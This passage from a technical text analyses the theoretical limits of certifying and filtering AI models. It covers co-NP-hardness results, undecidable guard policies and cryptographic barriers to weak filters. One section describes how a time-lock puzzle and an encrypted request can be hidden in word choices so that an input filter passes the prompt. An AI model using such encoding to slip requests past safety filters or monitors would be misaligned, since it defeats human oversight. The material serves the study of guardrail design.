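Some models are easy to certify even though their domains are enormous. One example from Feng and Stiller has a single attention head, the component of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. The head gives each token a positive weight b and a value v, which depend only on the token and its position, and computes the weighted average of the values. Suppose the model leaks if this average is above 0.6:

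Σ bᵢvᵢ / Σ bᵢ > 0.6

Multiplying both sides by the total weight gives

Σ bᵢ(vᵢ − 0.6) > 0

Each position now contributes separately to the sum, so the certifier can choose the worst token at each position independently. For example, if a prompt has two positions and each can hold "red" or "blue", the certifier can choose the worse word for the first position without considering the second.

| Position | Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
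|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Blue | 3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Red | 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | Blue | 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The highest possible total is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, from "red blue". This is negative, so no prompt leaks. With 1,000 positions there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, but the certifier would need to calculate only 2,000 contributions.

Certification still takes polynomial time if earlier layers process short stretches of neighbouring tokens before the head averages them. These stretches can grow no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. The result also requires exact arithmetic, deterministic answers and a simple threshold at the end.

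The method does not work for models with a second head, because the model then adds two averages with different total weights, and multiplying by both no longer leaves a separate contribution for each position. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification for models with two heads is co-NP-complete. It is also co-NP-complete for models with two layers that each have one head spanning the whole text. Real language models have many heads and layers, but these proofs apply to families of idealised models and do not establish how hard it is to certify any particular trained model.

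### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness leaves open how quickly an algorithm can solve 3-SAT in the worst case. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers have used ETH to derive hundreds of lower bounds on the time needed to solve other problems.

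In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2 to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

The factor after n slowly approaches zero, so for any ε > 0 the exponent eventually drops below εn. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, the factor is about 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The growth is only slightly slower than exponential and far from polynomial. SAT is still NP-complete, and whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time remains open.

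The proofs are recent, and there is limited evidence that others have checked them. Brunner and colleagues treat both as correct, as does Majdoddin (2026) in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint dated four days after OpenAI's announcement. Majdoddin mentions a Lean development of Anthropic's proof. A complete Lean proof would be strong evidence, although someone would still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one. Two other researchers calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search, and Majdoddin's model reproduces their figures. This supports the running-time arithmetic but doesn't test whether the algorithm is correct.

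Neither algorithm is useful in practice. Majdoddin estimates that the general version of Anthropic's algorithm would begin to beat the best existing methods at 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Improvements to the analysis lower this to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with 1,807 digits. The 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ estimate uses only the main term of the running time.

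OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but its main version amounts to exhaustive search when the number of variables is below 2 to the power of about 11 billion. A different algorithm might do better, since these figures apply only to known methods and their close relatives. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude models, which developed the proofs and checked the text under Majdoddin's direction, so the paper's estimates also deserve independent checking.

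Most results that relied on the ETH need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is compatible with the new algorithms. This hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c < 1. They show that many older lower bounds still hold under it in a slightly weaker form.

Feng and Stiller's completeness theorems do not depend on the ETH, so they are unaffected. One of their side results used it to show that certification time for some attention models must grow exponentially with the length of the local stretches. That proof no longer works as it stands, though a slightly weaker bound should follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

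### Policies that no guard can enforce perfectly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long study what a filter can do with no limit on its running time. They consider a generator that can emit every finite string, and define a policy as a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a given string is forbidden.

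One direction is easy, because if such a program exists, the guard can run it. For the other direction, suppose a perfect guard exists. To find out whether a string w is forbidden, a program can:

1. Try prompts and random choices one after another until the generator outputs w. This search must end because the generator can emit every string.
2. Give the guard that prompt and w.
3. Return the guard's decision, which is correct because the guard is perfect.

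This procedure decides the policy. So if a policy is undecidable, it has no perfect guard.

Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them to obtain a perfect guard, which cannot exist for an undecidable policy. In particular, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

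A policy about what programs do can easily be undecidable. Suppose a shop's assistant writes programs, and the policy forbids any program that would ever delete a customer's order. Take any program P that never deletes an order, and add a final step that does. The new program deletes an order exactly when P finishes, so a perfect filter could determine whether any such P finishes. This is essentially the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for all programs.

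A gate on the program's actions avoids the problem because it doesn't need to predict whether the program will delete an order. It can block the call when the program makes it. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor is perfect if the harmful actions are clearly specified and the monitor can observe and stop every action. No gate on tool calls helps if the harm is in the text itself and the policy on that text is undecidable.

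The theorem does not rule out a perfect guard when outputs have a maximum length. There are then only finitely many possible outputs, so a list of the forbidden ones would suffice in principle. The list may be impossibly long, though, and for an undecidable policy no single method can produce the right list for every maximum length.

The theorem also does not set a minimum average error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for more than, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Building this guard still requires knowing which strings in the set are permitted.

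Like a sampling bound, a low average error rate offers little protection against adversaries if the guard lets some forbidden outputs through. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, and each success causes a loss of 200 euros. The average loss is then at least 10 cents per use, however well the guard handles ordinary requests.

### Can every finite set of guardrails be broken?

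Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued in 2026 that every finite set of guardrails can be broken. This is false without further conditions. A guard that blocks every output has no bypass, although it is useless. Some useful guards also have no bypass. A program can check perfectly whether a text contains a banned phrase, and the solver proved that the repaired refund gate blocks all eight forbidden cases.

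A narrower version follows from the theorem of Amer and colleagues. Any finite set of guards can be combined into one guard that blocks an output if at least one of them does. If the policy is undecidable and the generator can emit every string, the combined guard makes infinitely many mistakes, no matter how many guards are in the set.

But all of these mistakes could be permitted outputs that the guard wrongly blocks. Proving that a bypass exists also requires assuming that the guard wrongly blocks only finitely many outputs. Infinitely many forbidden outputs then get through, but the proof doesn't show that anyone could find one in a reasonable time.

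### Filters with less computing power than the model

Cryptography provides a different kind of limit. A filter is often much smaller than the model it guards, because a large filter would add delay and cost. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a prompt can hide something that the model has enough time to uncover but the filter doesn't.

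The main tool in these theorems is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else is believed to need all t steps, one after another.

For example, take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. A solver who doesn't know the factors of 77 starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the creator needs only 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that the factors are very hard to find.

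The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request in an innocent-looking prompt. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as which of several equivalent words to use. In the construction, the bits of a puzzle and an encrypted request, which both look random, determine these choices. A specially built model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

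The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that both exist, but nobody has proved it.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle, and the filter must pass nearly all of them.
- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take a million steps, for instance, the filter might be limited to a thousand.
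- The model has the special ability to unpack the hidden request. The theorem proves that such models exist, not that every language model is one.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They construct a special model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. In this construction, recognising harm takes far longer than the filter is allowed to run. The result doesn't rule out the output filter that replaces every leak, because that filter has a fast judge. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

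Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that developers should spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorems support a narrower claim, that no efficient external filter works for every possible model and every definition of harm. A company that filters its own model can also inspect the model's internals. The result is more troubling for a regulator or customer who has to trust a model without seeing inside it, and they argue that auditors should have access to model weights.

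### Why solver proofs still succeed

Each of these theorems requires something that the repaired refund gate lacks.

| Result | What it requires | The refund gate |
|---|---|---|
| Certification is co-NP-complete | A method that handles every rule set, however large | One set of three rules |
| No perfect guard exists | An undecidable policy and unlimited outputs | A policy that a program can evaluate, and 32 possible cases |
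| Weak input filters fail | Varied inputs and a model that can unpack hidden requests | Five true-or-false facts, with no hidden request |

NP-completeness and co-NP-completeness describe how worst-case difficulty can grow with problem size, which doesn't apply to a single rule set of fixed size. The reduction from 3-SAT also builds models that encode arbitrary formulas, including very hard ones, whereas people usually write access rules to be understood. A solver may still struggle with a particular rule set, but the theorem can't be used to predict which one.

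The size of a filter's domain is a poor guide to how hard the filter is to certify. The forum's user-name filter accepts names of any length, yet a program can certify it by checking three states. A domain of ten-word texts is finite but far too large to test one input at a time.

The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every possible filter, unless widely held beliefs about NP are wrong. They don't rule out a short certificate for one particular filter, even a large learned one. Amer and colleagues point out that programs provide a precedent. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, but engineers have formally verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4.
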